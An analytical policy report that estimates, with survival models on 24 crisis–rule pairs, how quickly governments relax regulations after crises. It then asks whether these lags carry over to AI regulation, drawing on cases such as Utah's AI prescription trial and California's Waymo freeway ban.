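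Officials also relaxed other rules. The Army secretary waived a restriction on armour steel so that the Pentagon could buy it from more countries. The Pentagon normally finishes testing a weapon before sending it to troops, but it ordered thousands of these vehicles before operational testing began. Defence Secretary Robert Gates focused on speeding up the purchase in a memo of 2 May 2007 (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2007), and he soon gave the programme priority with suppliers.

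Each of these decisions needed little more than a signature, but production took time to grow. One company built 10 vehicles in February 2007, and by March 2008 total output had reached 6,935. The government paid to expand steel and tyre production, and some manufacturers bought steel before they had orders.

Finished vehicles then went to a naval centre in South Carolina, where workers installed radios and other equipment in 27 main configurations. The first ten sat for almost two weeks before the work started, and it took another two weeks. Manufacturers had delivered 9,121 vehicles by May 2008, but GAO counted only about 6,600 with troops in July.

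This programme was fast by military standards and used existing technology, but it still took 11 months from the first contract to reach initial operational capability, and almost three years to put nearly 14,000 vehicles into use. Shippers also needed time to use the 2026 Jones Act waiver, even though their ships already existed.

### How long the licence waivers lasted

The old rule may return before a manufacturer is ready to use the relaxed one. The medical licensing waivers of March 2020 are a useful test because many states relaxed the same rule at almost the same time but ended their waivers at different times.

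Avalere Health's *Emergency State Licensing Flexibilities May Improve Provider Access* counted 49 states that, by 5 May 2020, let clinicians with out-of-state licences practise. The later figures come from the medical boards' tracker and from the Alliance for Connected Care's *State Emergency Declarations* (2022), a list kept by a group that promotes remote care. The American Academy of Audiology's *COVID-19 State Telehealth and Licensure Expansion Dashboard* (2022) gives the alliance's figure for June.

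| Date | States with relaxed licensing rules |
|---|---|
| 5 May 2020 | 49 |
| December 2020 | 41, plus 2 closed to new applicants |
| 8 March 2022 | 24 |
| 15 June 2022 | 13 |
| 16 December 2022 | 9 |

About half of the states therefore still had relaxed rules nearly two years after the pandemic began, and fewer than one in five did by the end of 2022. These counts do not quite form a survival curve, because the two trackers use different definitions and a state can end a waiver and later reinstate it. The alliance's March count also includes Iowa, which was only giving clinicians until May to get a licence.

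How long a waiver lasted did not depend only on the official emergency. The Alliance for Connected Care reported that in December 2022, Indiana, New Hampshire and Vermont still had some flexibility after ending their emergencies, while Connecticut and Delaware had let their flexibilities expire even though the emergency continued.

### What happened when waivers expired

Use of out-of-state telemedicine fell when state licensure waivers ended, but did not stop. *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships* (Bressman, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared three states where waivers expired in mid-2021 (Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin) with five where they continued for at least another year (California, Georgia, Indiana, New Hampshire and New York).

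One study used a large insurer's claims to identify 55,845 pairs of patients and out-of-state clinicians who had met at least twice between March 2020 and April 2021, including at least once remotely. It then checked whether each pair met again between July 2021 and June 2022.

The odds of another visit were 24% lower where the waiver had expired. If half of the pairs would have met again under a continuing waiver, this means about 43% did so without one. The drop was larger for pairs who lived more than about 200 miles apart. The researchers found no difference among pairs in which the clinician already held a licence in the patient's state, which supports the idea that the licensing rule caused the drop.

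One result fits that idea less well. The odds of an in-person visit fell by 27% and those of a remote visit by only 10%, even though a doctor does not need a licence in a patient's home state to see that patient at an office in another state. Some patients may have stopped seeing their out-of-state doctor altogether once remote visits became difficult. But patients in the states with expired waivers also lived much farther from their clinicians, and the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for that difference.

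Bressman and colleagues suggest that remote visits continued partly because many clinicians did not know the rules had changed. Restored rules, like relaxed ones, can evidently take time to affect behaviour.

### Becoming permanent or lapsing

Arizona and Alabama both let in out-of-state doctors in 2020 but later took opposite approaches. In 2021 Arizona passed a law that permanently lets health professionals licensed in another state treat Arizona patients remotely if they register and have a clean disciplinary record.

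Alabama's governor ended the state's emergency on 6 July 2021, declared a new one on 13 August that restored the relaxed licensing rules, and let them expire on 31 October. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' tracker, Alabama abolished its special licence for remote care across state lines in April 2022. Doctors from elsewhere then generally needed a full licence or one obtained through an agreement between states, with an exception for those who treated only a few patients a year.

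By May 2023 the same tracker listed only two states with open pandemic waivers, but 21 with a long-term or permanent arrangement for remote care across state lines. Some of those arrangements predate the pandemic, but states did not always return to the old rule when a waiver ended.

The federal relaxation for prescribing controlled drugs took much longer to become permanent. The DEA first let doctors prescribe these drugs without an in-person examination on 16 March 2020, then extended the permission repeatedly. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date it was due to end. The DEA's permanent replacement, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), appeared on 2 December 2026 and takes effect on that same January date.

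The temporary change came 55 days after the first US case, and the permanent one takes effect 2,482 days, or almost seven years, after the temporary one. The permanent rule is stricter. Doctors will need a special registration to prescribe to patients they have never examined in person, and they must meet new record-keeping and reporting requirements. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists, will be able to prescribe the most tightly controlled group of drugs to these patients. The DEA is keeping the temporary permission in force until 15 August 2027 to ease the transition.

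### The take-up lag and the expected life

A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the take-up lag and the expected life of the relaxation as well as the legal lag. If a relaxation lasts *L* days and people need *U* days to start using it, they can use it for only *L* − *U* days, or not at all if *U* is longer. Some hurricane waivers of the shipping law lasted less than three weeks, which is long enough for a tanker already nearby but far too short for anyone who has to build something first.

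How soon people use a relaxed rule can depend on how long they expect the relaxation to last, if they must invest before they can use it. They may expect it to end much sooner than it does. Remote prescribing stayed legal for years, but nobody could have counted on that in March 2020. Clinics risked little by trying it, because they could start at once with the doctors they had.

A manufacturer would have faced a harder choice. Suppose it needs 11 months to prepare, and the rule is relaxed by a 90-day waiver that the government must renew three times to cover that period. If each renewal has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, which leaves about a 49% chance that the old rule returns before the firm sells anything.

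## What distribution of lags do the records support?

A forecaster needs the probability that a rule is still in force a given number of days after a trigger. A list of individual lags does not give that probability, and estimating it means combining very different crises. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for wars, pandemics and financial crises together, although a few studies come close.

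### The nearest published work

*In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) follows 2,139 EU legislative proposals between 1999 and 2024. It codes which responded to any of seven crises, including the financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and fits a survival model that treats unfinished proposals as censored. In one version of the model, crisis-related proposals had a hazard of adoption about 1.78 times that of other proposals.

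If the hazard is constant over time, a hazard ratio of 1.78 would cut the average time for an adopted law from 639 days to about 360. This speed-up is far smaller than the roughly tenfold one for measures that governments chose to rush, probably because many crisis-related proposals are not rushed.

The study measures time from when the European Commission proposes a law, so it misses the recognition lag and much of the decision lag. It also includes laws that tighten rules, such as two packages of stricter budget rules for the eurozone that took 405 and 545 days. It excludes emergency measures on which the European Parliament has no vote, such as the 2022 regulation on renewable energy permits.

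*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) does measure from the start of the crisis, but it covers only American bank panics. The time from the first major failures to a government backstop for depositors fell from 816 days in 1930–33 to 18 in 2008 and 2 in 2023. These are rescues, and the trend depends on which event starts each count. The 1930s count starts with the failure of the Bank of United States, more than two years before the worst of the panic, while the 2008 count starts with Lehman's failure. The 2008 lag would be 421 days if counted from August 2007, when BNP Paribas froze its funds, and the 1930s lag would be 20 days if counted from when Michigan closed its banks. Ova acknowledges that part of the fall reflects faster bank runs and the spread of a policy that did not exist in 1930.

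*Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces 14 studies of how crises affect policy, mostly about public opinion, institutions and identity politics. Their main lesson for a forecaster is that crises can reinforce inertia as well as break it. One found that Israeli prime ministers rarely changed the cabinet's agenda at the last minute during national crises, because coalition partners had negotiated it.

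### What the averages leave out

Any pooled estimate of the lag depends heavily on how it treats rules that stayed in place. In the 2020 banking data, the average lags for measures that countries took were 45 to 62 days. But Brei and Gadanecz put the chance of easing a bank-level rule within 100 days at 44% with a coordinating body and 27% without one.

The simplest way to turn such a percentage into a median is to assume a constant hazard, *h*. The share of rules still in force after *t* days is *S(t)* = e^(−*ht*), and the median is ln 2 / *h*. If 44% of rules have changed by day 100, 56% remain, so *h* = −ln 0.56 / 100, or about 0.0058 a day. The median is then ln 2 / 0.0058, or about 120 days.

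| Evidence | Share with action | Implied median in days |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-level rules, countries with a coordinating body | 44% by day 100 | 120 |
| Bank-level rules, countries without one | 27% by day 100 | 220 |
| Bank distress episodes with any new rescue tool | 55% within a year | 317 |

These medians are two to seven times the averages for measures that countries took, mainly because the averages leave out countries that never acted. The restarting clock also contributes to the difference.

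A constant hazard is itself a simplification. Brei and Gadanecz tried six shapes for the survival curve, and the best fit was the Gompertz, in which the hazard rises or falls steadily over time. If the hazard falls once the initial alarm has passed, the true medians are longer than 120 and 220 days, and some countries may never act. The EU data suggest such a decline. In the years after 2009, crisis-related proposals had about five times the hazard of other proposals in their first eight months, but only about twice over their whole life.

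The last row comes from Adler and Boissay and concerns rescue tools, so it is weak evidence about rules. They report that governments set up an average of 1.6 central bank lending schemes in the first year of distress. That average can mislead because it excludes episodes in which the government used no tool within two years.

### Twenty-four crisis–rule pairs

The next table combines 24 pairs from the earlier sections. The dates come from published sources, but the selection of pairs and all estimates based on it are new. A plus sign marks a rule that had not changed when observation stopped.

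| Crisis and trigger | Rule | Instrument | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing power** | | | |
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | Jones Act, petroleum | Waiver | 3 |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Ukrainian competitive tendering | Cabinet resolution | 4 |
| Influenza, 21 April 2009 | FDA approval of tests and drug uses | Emergency authorisation | 6 |
| Attack on Iran, 28 February 2026 | Jones Act, 659 categories of goods | Waiver | 17 |
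| COVID-19, 21 January 2020 | Medicare licence rule | Waiver | 54 |
| COVID-19, same trigger | State medical licences, median of ten states | Mostly executive orders | 58 |
| Infant formula recall, 17 February 2022 | Requirements for imported formula | Enforcement discretion | 88 |
| Invasion of South Korea, 25 June 1950 | Advertising of US contracts, beyond urgent purchases | Proclamation | 174 |
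| US drought, 30 August 2012 | Ethanol requirement | Waiver refused | 78+ |
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | Jones Act, farm goods | No waiver | 124+ |
| COVID-19, 21 January 2020 | Limits on advanced nurses, most restrictive states | No order | 345+ |
| COVID-19, same trigger | US safeguards against challenge trials | No approval | 345+ |
| **New law or rule** | | | |
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Remaining US contract law | Statute, then order | 20 |
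| Michigan closes its banks, 14 February 1933 | Limits on currency and bank shares | Statute | 23 |
| Lehman fails, 15 September 2008 | International fair-value accounting | Accounting standard | 28 |
| German attack in the west, 10 May 1940 | Advertising of US Navy contracts | Statute | 49 |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | German permits for gas terminals | Statute | 97 |
| Lehman fails, 15 September 2008 | US fair-value accounting | Accounting guidance | 206 |
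| Invasion of South Korea, 25 June 1950 | Remaining US contract law | Revived statute, then order | 222 |
| Outbreak of war in Britain, 4 August 1914 | Craft restrictions | Statute | 332 |
| Bank of United States closes, 11 December 1930 | Assets backing the currency | Statute | 443 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 20 March 2003 | Rules for buying urgent equipment | Statute | 588 |
| First AIDS cases reported, 5 June 1981 | Access to experimental drugs | Regulation | 2,208 |
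| COVID-19, 21 January 2020 | Limits on drone deliveries | No general change | 161+ |

The table includes at most two relaxations from any crisis. It includes Jones Act waivers for only two shocks, because including all seven waivers would make them dominate the upper half of the table. Someone else could reasonably choose different rows.

The dates for the unchanged rules also involve judgement. A drought has no clear first day, so the ethanol count runs from the request for public comments to the refusal. Farm groups had asked for a shipping waiver for the rest of 2005, so that count stops on 31 December. The counts for nurses and challenge trials stop at the end of 2020, and the count for drones stops at the end of June 2020, roughly when Brookings reviewed the pandemic's rule changes.

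### The survival curve

The next table gives Kaplan–Meier estimates for the 24 pairs. It groups the first ten relaxations because no case is censored before day 78.

| Days | Rules under observation just before | Relaxations | Share still in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 24 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 17–28 | 21 | 4 | 70.8% |
| 49–58 | 17 | 3 | 58.3% |
| 88 | 13 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 97 | 12 | 1 | 49.4% |
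| 174 | 9 | 1 | 43.9% |
| 206 | 8 | 1 | 38.4% |
| 222 | 7 | 1 | 32.9% |
| 332 | 6 | 1 | 27.4% |
| 443 | 3 | 1 | 18.3% |
| 588 | 2 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 2,208 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

After day 58, 14 of the 24 rules (58.3%) are still in force. Observation of the ethanol rule ends on day 78, which leaves 13. The relaxation on day 88 therefore lowers the estimated share still in force to 53.8% (58.3% × 12/13). The one on day 97 lowers it to 49.4% (53.8% × 11/12), so the median lag is 97 days. A conventional 95% confidence interval is wide, from 49 to 332 days, and even that assumes the 24 pairs are independent.

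The right-hand end of the curve is badly misleading. It reaches zero because the longest observation is a relaxation, even though five of the rules never changed. Treating the ethanol requirement and the safeguards against challenge trials as censored assumes that they would eventually have been relaxed, at the same rate as the other rules.

The opposite assumption is that the crisis would never have changed any of the five rules. They then stay under observation indefinitely, and the curve levels off at 5/24, or about 21%. The next table gives medians under both assumptions and with the five rules dropped.

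| Treatment of the five unchanged rules | All pairs | Existing power | New law or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 58 | 54 | 206 |
| Censored (Kaplan–Meier) | 97 | 88 | 206 |
| Counted as never changing | 174 | 88 | 222 |

The pooled median triples between the top and bottom rows, although the dates are the same in both. For rules that an official could already suspend, dropping the cases in which the rule stayed in place cuts the median by more than a third. For rules that needed a new law, dropping those cases barely changes the median, but only because the table has just one of them. Unlike a refused waiver, which often leaves a record, a bill that nobody drafted leaves none.

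### A curve that allows for rules that never change

The Kaplan–Meier curve has no separate term for rules that a crisis will not loosen. A mixture model does:

*S(t)* = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *S*₀(*t*)

Here *p* is the never-relaxed share and *S*₀(*t*) is the survival curve for the rules that do eventually change. A lognormal curve is a reasonable choice for *S*₀, because the lags are all positive and a few are extremely long. It means that the logarithms of the lags follow a normal distribution:

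*S*₀(*t*) = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*) / σ)

The symbol *m* is the median lag among rules that change, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of those lags, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

The eight relaxations under existing powers give *m* = 22 days and σ of about 1.5. The eleven new laws and rules give *m* = 144 days and almost the same σ. With a spread this large, about two thirds of the lags under existing powers should fall between 5 and 99 days, and about two thirds of those for new laws and rules between 32 and 645 days.

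Suppose officials already have the power to suspend a rule, and that 30% of such rules never change, so *p* = 0.3. For day 30, (ln 30 − ln 22) / 1.5 is 0.21, and Φ(0.21) is about 0.58. So 58% of the rules that will ever change have done so by then, and *S*₀, the share that have not, is 0.42. The share of all rules still in force is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.42, or about 59%, and the chance of a relaxation within 30 days is 41%.

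| Instrument | Never-relaxed share, *p* | Relaxed by day 30 | Relaxed by day 100 | Relaxed by day 365 | Median in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing power | 0 | 58% | 84% | 97% | 22 |
| Existing power | 0.3 | 41% | 59% | 68% | 51 |
| Existing power | 0.5 | 29% | 42% | 48% | None |
| New law or rule | 0 | 15% | 40% | 73% | 144 |
| New law or rule | 0.3 | 10% | 28% | 51% | 337 |
| New law or rule | 0.5 | 7% | 20% | 37% | None |

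When half of the rules never change, the share still in force never drops below half, so the lag has no median. A forecaster who quotes a median lag is assuming that most rules eventually change.

The records do not determine *p*. The 21% in the pooled table depends on how many unchanged rules the earlier sections happened to describe. The few studies that looked at every jurisdiction provide better evidence, but their results vary widely. By May 2020, 49 states had allowed doctors or other clinicians licensed elsewhere to practice, which puts *p* close to zero for that rule. For restrictions on advanced nurses, *p* is above one half, because most of the states that had them issued no order to expand the nurses' powers.

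Broader studies suggest that a low *p* is unusual for rules that weren't designed to be suspended. *Policies in Hard Times* found that financial crises had no significant effect on market liberalisation in democracies and reversed some of it in autocracies. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* found that regulatory restrictions in American states grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. This growth doesn't contradict the record of waivers, because a state can add restrictions while waiving others, but counting waivers alone would miss the added restrictions.

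A high *p* is also hard to distinguish from a long tail, because a curve that is flat at 40% when the records stop might still fall over the following ten years.

### Changing the trigger

Earlier sections listed several possible triggers for many of these cases, so the estimates can be rerun with the earliest defensible trigger for each pair and again with the latest.

The early version measures the lag from the German invasion of Poland for both 1940s contract laws, from August 2007 for the accounting changes, from December 1930 for the 1933 banking act, and from the start of the war in Afghanistan for the equipment law. The pooled median rises from 97 to 332 days. The median for new laws rises from 206 to 443 days, while the median for existing powers stays at 88 because most of those cases began with a sudden event.

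The late version measures each lag from roughly when the need became obvious or action became possible. It counts the pandemic rules from the president's declaration of 13 March 2020, the Korean War measures from the Chinese offensive, the British craft rules from the committee report of February 1915, and access to AIDS drugs from the AZT trial. The pooled median falls to 69 days, with medians of 21 days for existing powers and 94 days for new laws.

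The early dates suit a forecast that starts at the first sign of trouble, and the late dates suit one that starts when a government already wants to remove the rule.

### One pandemic is close to one observation

Counting each of the hundreds of waivers from 2020 separately would make the estimate look more precise than it is. If the 49 states that let in outside clinicians each had a row at 58 days, the table would have 72 rows. The pooled share relaxed by day 58 would rise from 42% to 81%, and the median would fall to 58 days. The confidence interval would become very narrow, even though the added rows would show only that American states acted at about the same time.

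Under a standard formula, *m* observations from one cluster are worth about *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the share of all variation that lies between clusters. The ten states with dated orders took between 43 and 80 days from the first US case. The logarithms of their lags have a standard deviation of only 0.15, compared with about 1.5 across the eight relaxations under existing powers. That makes ρ about 0.99, so 49 states are worth barely more than one observation of how long a crisis takes to loosen a licensing rule.

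Cases from different countries are less independent than they might seem. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont summarise a study that found similar patterns of policy change during COVID-19 in 80 countries, whatever their federal or party structure. Brei and Gadanecz calculated their statistical errors by region because neighbouring countries learn from each other and may coordinate.

Small crises can also produce clusters of waivers. In 2011 the US government issued almost fifty separate Jones Act waivers, according to Papavizas and Shapiro, but they all followed from one decision to sell oil from the emergency reserve.

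Because the states all faced the same pandemic, comparing them shows which rules governors were willing to loosen. The contrast between rules on licences and rules on nurses' powers is probably the best evidence on the share of rules that are never relaxed. But the comparison cannot show how the next crisis will differ from this one.

The 24 pairs come from 14 crises, and leaving out one whole crisis at a time is a fairer test of how much the pooled result depends on any of them. The pooled median stays at 97 days in eight of the 14 tests, falls to 88 without the Korean War and rises to 174 in the other five. The median for existing powers ranges from 58 to 88 days, and the median for new laws from 206 to 222. COVID-19 supplies five rows, but removing it changes none of the three medians because its two relaxations and three unchanged rules roughly offset each other.

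The pooled median lag in the table is 88 days for crises since 2000 and 222 days for older ones. Governments may have become faster, as Ova argues, but the older rows are a poor basis for measuring a trend because they include no unchanged rules and only one case of an existing power.

### Missing cases

The historical record over-represents rules that changed, especially famous changes, so the sample makes relaxation look more likely and faster than it was. Dropping rows cannot reveal the cases missing from the table.

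The public record of Jones Act waivers is incomplete, even though the waivers are dated and signed. Papavizas and Shapiro note that customs officials do not routinely publish their approvals, and the Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act* describes its table of defence waivers as a partial list. Refusals are even harder to find. Winston & Strawn report that the government has turned down many requests, including some meant to deal with civil unrest, spoiling cargo or unexpected ship repairs, but the table includes none of these.

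A few missing cases would change the result. Adding five rules that held for a full year raises the pooled median from 97 to 206 days, and adding ten raises it beyond a year. Adding five unchanged rules to the group that officials could already suspend would leave that group without a median.

Slow crises also tend to drop out of pooled studies because they have no clear trigger. Congress loosened the rules for American savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgages, in 1980 and 1982. *Do financial regulators act in the public's interest?* (2022) traces the associations' distress to the very high interest rates of that period. But Adler and Boissay point out that one well-known list dates the savings and loan crisis to 1984–1991 and another to 1988 alone. Both lists place the crisis years after Congress loosened the rules, so a pooled study would have to discard the case or invent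 a trigger.

Notorious delays are also memorable, which biases the records somewhat in the other direction. The AIDS and infant formula cases are well documented partly because officials were so slow. This probably exaggerates the spread of the lags, but it can hardly offset the omission of all the rules that nobody recorded.

### One curve or two?

The tests give the following medians. The row for missing cases adds five unchanged rules to each column separately.

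| Test | All pairs | Existing power | New law or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 97 | 88 | 206 |
| Earliest triggers | 332 | 88 | 443 |
| Latest triggers | 69 | 21 | 94 |
| One crisis left out at a time | 88–174 | 58–88 | 206–222 |
| 49 states counted separately | 58 | 58 | 206 |
| Five more unchanged rules | 206 | None | 443 |

For a rule that officials can already suspend, the median lag stays between about three weeks and three months in every test of the dates and the choice of crises. For a rule that needs a new law or regulation, the range is about three to fifteen months. Both ranges assume that most rules are eventually loosened, and the last row shows how easily that assumption could fail for rules that officials can already suspend.

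The pooled range of 58 to 332 days is much less useful, because the pooled median depends on the mix of rows. The table has 12 pairs of each kind, and including more hurricanes or more statutes would change the median. The pooled median is also a poor estimate for any particular rule, because it combines waivers with acts of Congress.

The statistical case for separate curves for existing powers and new laws is weaker than the medians suggest. In a log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 43% of the time if the instrument made no difference. This is partly because changes under existing powers came faster, but more of the rules those powers covered never changed. Among rules that did change, the relaxation under an existing power came sooner in 71 of the 88 possible comparisons with a new law.

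The practical case for treating the two kinds of rule separately is stronger. Before a crisis begins, a forecaster can usually look up whether a power to suspend a rule exists, and there is little reason to ignore it. The difference is greatest in the first days. Three of the 12 rules under existing powers changed within a week, while the fastest new law took 20 days, and Congress had already loosened the most important contract rule by then. A single curve would give both kinds of rule the same one-in-eight chance of changing in the first week, which is too low for a shipping waiver and almost certainly too high for a statute.

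The evidence does not support a separate curve for each instrument. Enforcement discretion is usually the quickest, but the table includes only one case of it, infant formula, at 88 days.

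## Do these lags carry over to AI, and how should a forecast use them?

The median lags were about three weeks to three months under existing powers and three to fifteen months for new laws, but they come mostly from cases where the government wanted to remove the rule. It is less clear whether governments will want to remove the rules that hold back AI. Writers disagree about this, and much of their disagreement is over which earlier technology AI resembles.

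### Nuclear weapons or nuclear power?

Safety rules made nuclear power expensive and helped keep it a minor source of energy in most countries, but arms control agreements did not stop several governments from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expect AI regulation to look more like arms control. They ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual rate. Governments could prevent this by restricting the training of large models, requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms, or using intellectual property law to keep data from AI companies. But these rules would have to hold across much of the world for decades, while the rewards for breaking them grew and training became cheaper. They therefore think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, though they accept that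 it may delay it.

A delay of two years would be consistent with that judgement, so we can infer little from it about what will be legal in 2028. Their main historical example also supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines, but people smuggled both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Parliament gave up. The bans failed, yet they stayed in law for decades. Evasion would also be harder for a hospital, which can't easily hide an unlicensed doctor from its insurer, than it was for someone smuggling a blueprint.

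In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that competition between countries would push governments to loosen their rules. If the United States refused to allow rapid construction by robots, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow it and multiply its income a hundredfold. Other governments would then face pressure from voters who wanted the same and from generals who feared falling behind. Nuclear power created no such pressure, because a country that built reactors could not supply the whole world with cheap electricity, and nobody lost the Cold War for lack of civilian reactors. Shulman does think that an agreement between the great powers could slow growth significantly, but it would have to be far broader than the national rules that held back reactors.

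Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that when an AI system fails in a hospital or on a road, most of the harm falls on the country that allowed it, as with a reactor accident, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign that rivalry with China was making the United States adopt AI carelessly, and noted that state legislators had introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024.

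Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they see the law as only one of several things slowing it down. They had earlier listed about 50 cases where statistical prediction is used to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk of child maltreatment, and found that most relied on techniques that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason newer techniques have been slow to spread. For example, one tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists safety, learning, organisational change, laws and norms as limits on the spread of AI.

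If that is right, loosening a rule may lead to little new activity, as happened with buprenorphine prescribing. But evidence about older prediction tools is a weak guide to current systems, and driverless taxis have already spread in a field where mistakes can kill. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

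The two sides are partly describing different activities. Shulman focuses mainly on factories, power plants and military production, which can move to a permissive country or give a rival an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on accidents in the settings where people use AI. A patient in Ohio gains little from a permissive medical law in Abu Dhabi, so competition between countries should loosen the rules on data centres well before the rules on doctors.

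Doctors and lawyers also have more political influence than most workers machines have replaced. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a forum post, predicts that frightened professionals will press for bans on AI in certain jobs, more licensing, and liability for model makers. One commenter replies that greatly slowing AI in the United States would require new federal laws, which the technology industry could block by winning over the House, the Senate, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy. The post's author answers that agencies could stretch their existing powers.

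For licensed work, the commenter's argument mostly applies in reverse. The law already reserves this work for humans, so AI companies need a new law, and the professions need only one ally to block it. The protectionist forecast is therefore more plausible for medicine than for software, where no licence is required.

### A race has no first day

Every lag in the pooled table is measured from a dated trigger, but an arms race doesn't have one. A forecaster could count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, from the first Chinese model to match an American one, or from one of many speeches.

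Fear of a rival has also changed the law less than politicians' speeches suggest. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to stay ahead of China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. It covered laws aimed specifically at AI and would not have opened licensed professions to machines, so the vote is only indirect evidence about occupational licensing.

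Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that loosening rules to win the AI race is itself dangerous. He says it doesn't produce the promised lasting lead, faster innovation or better security. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that permanently gives up a safeguard may gain an advantage for only about a year or less. Deregulation would also make it easier for hostile groups to use AI for disinformation or biological weapons.

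The argument about leads is the strongest of the three. The claim that rules help innovation relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, which may not carry over to AI. Abiri's case against deregulation is compatible with a forecast that it will happen, because governments can loosen rules for bad reasons. Abiri himself thinks the policy persists because it suits companies and politicians.

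A sudden shock within the race, such as a crippling cyberattack or a rival's unexpected military success, could provide a starting date, as the fall of France did for American procurement law in 1940. The historical lags would apply from that date, but the forecaster would have to estimate separately when the shock will come. If the chance of such a shock is 20% a year, the median wait for it is about three years, so whether the law then takes one month or four to change hardly affects the total.

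Even a sharp shock could push the law either way, because governments tend to loosen rules that block a remedy and tighten those that failed to prevent a harm. AI could be both a remedy and a source of harm in the same crisis. After an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, officials might rush to approve an AI-designed vaccine and also restrict the models that gave biological advice. If the crisis were mass unemployment caused by AI, licensing rules would look like protection for workers.

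Public distrust makes the second response more likely. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how worries about children's safety, deepfakes, fraud and above all jobs could lead politicians to slow AI or burden it with rules. In a later essay, introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor set out the drawbacks of extraordinary intervention and call for better ordinary policy. A government that took this advice would rarely declare the kind of emergency that allows a waiver.

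### Relaxations and restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Governments have already begun to loosen some rules that affect AI and tighten others. The starting dates below are the best available, but only the last marks the kind of outside event that makes a good trigger.

| Clock starts | Change | Direction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025: US president declares an energy emergency | Interior Department shortens environmental reviews of energy projects, 23 April 2025 | Looser | 93 |
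| Same date | President orders agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, 23 July 2025 | Looser once agencies act | 184 |
| 1 May 2024: Utah's law on AI trials takes effect | Utah announces that an AI system may renew prescriptions, 6 January 2026 | Looser | 615 |
| 5 November 2026: Waymo cars enter a closed construction zone | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, 11 November 2026 | Tighter | 6 |

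President Trump declared the energy emergency on his first day in office, so its timing depended more on the election than on any change in the power supply. The Interior Department then used emergency provisions in existing rules to cut some environmental reviews from about a year to about 14 days. The faster reviews helped mines, pipelines and some power plants on federal land. They did not cover data centres, although data centres' demand for electricity was one of the arguments for building more supply.

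The order of 23 July concerned data centres, but it mostly directed agencies to find or write exemptions, so it does not end the lag as defined for the historical cases. A developer may also need a local building permit and a grid connection, neither of which the president controls.

No event stands out as the trigger for the Pentagon's changes. In March 2025 the defence secretary made an existing fast route the preferred way to buy software. In January 2026 a new AI strategy set up a board that could waive internal requirements, but not statutes, when they delayed the use of AI. Because Congress had loosened procurement law after earlier wars, the department could make many changes by memo.

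Utah's trial is the closest recent case to replacing a licensed professional. A 2024 law lets a state office suspend rules by agreement with a company that wants to test an AI product. Under one such agreement, an AI system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The 615 days include the wait for a suitable company to come forward, and the state had no crisis forcing it to hurry. Five months earlier, by contrast, Illinois had banned AI systems from providing therapy.

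Of these changes, the freeway order has the clearest dates. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Its cars could still use city streets, and the company limited freeway driving in its other markets without being ordered to.

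A lag of six days is as short as for most Jones Act waivers, but it could be counted from an earlier date. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The full bar came 177 days after those incidents. In 2023 the same department suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise 22 days after a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian.

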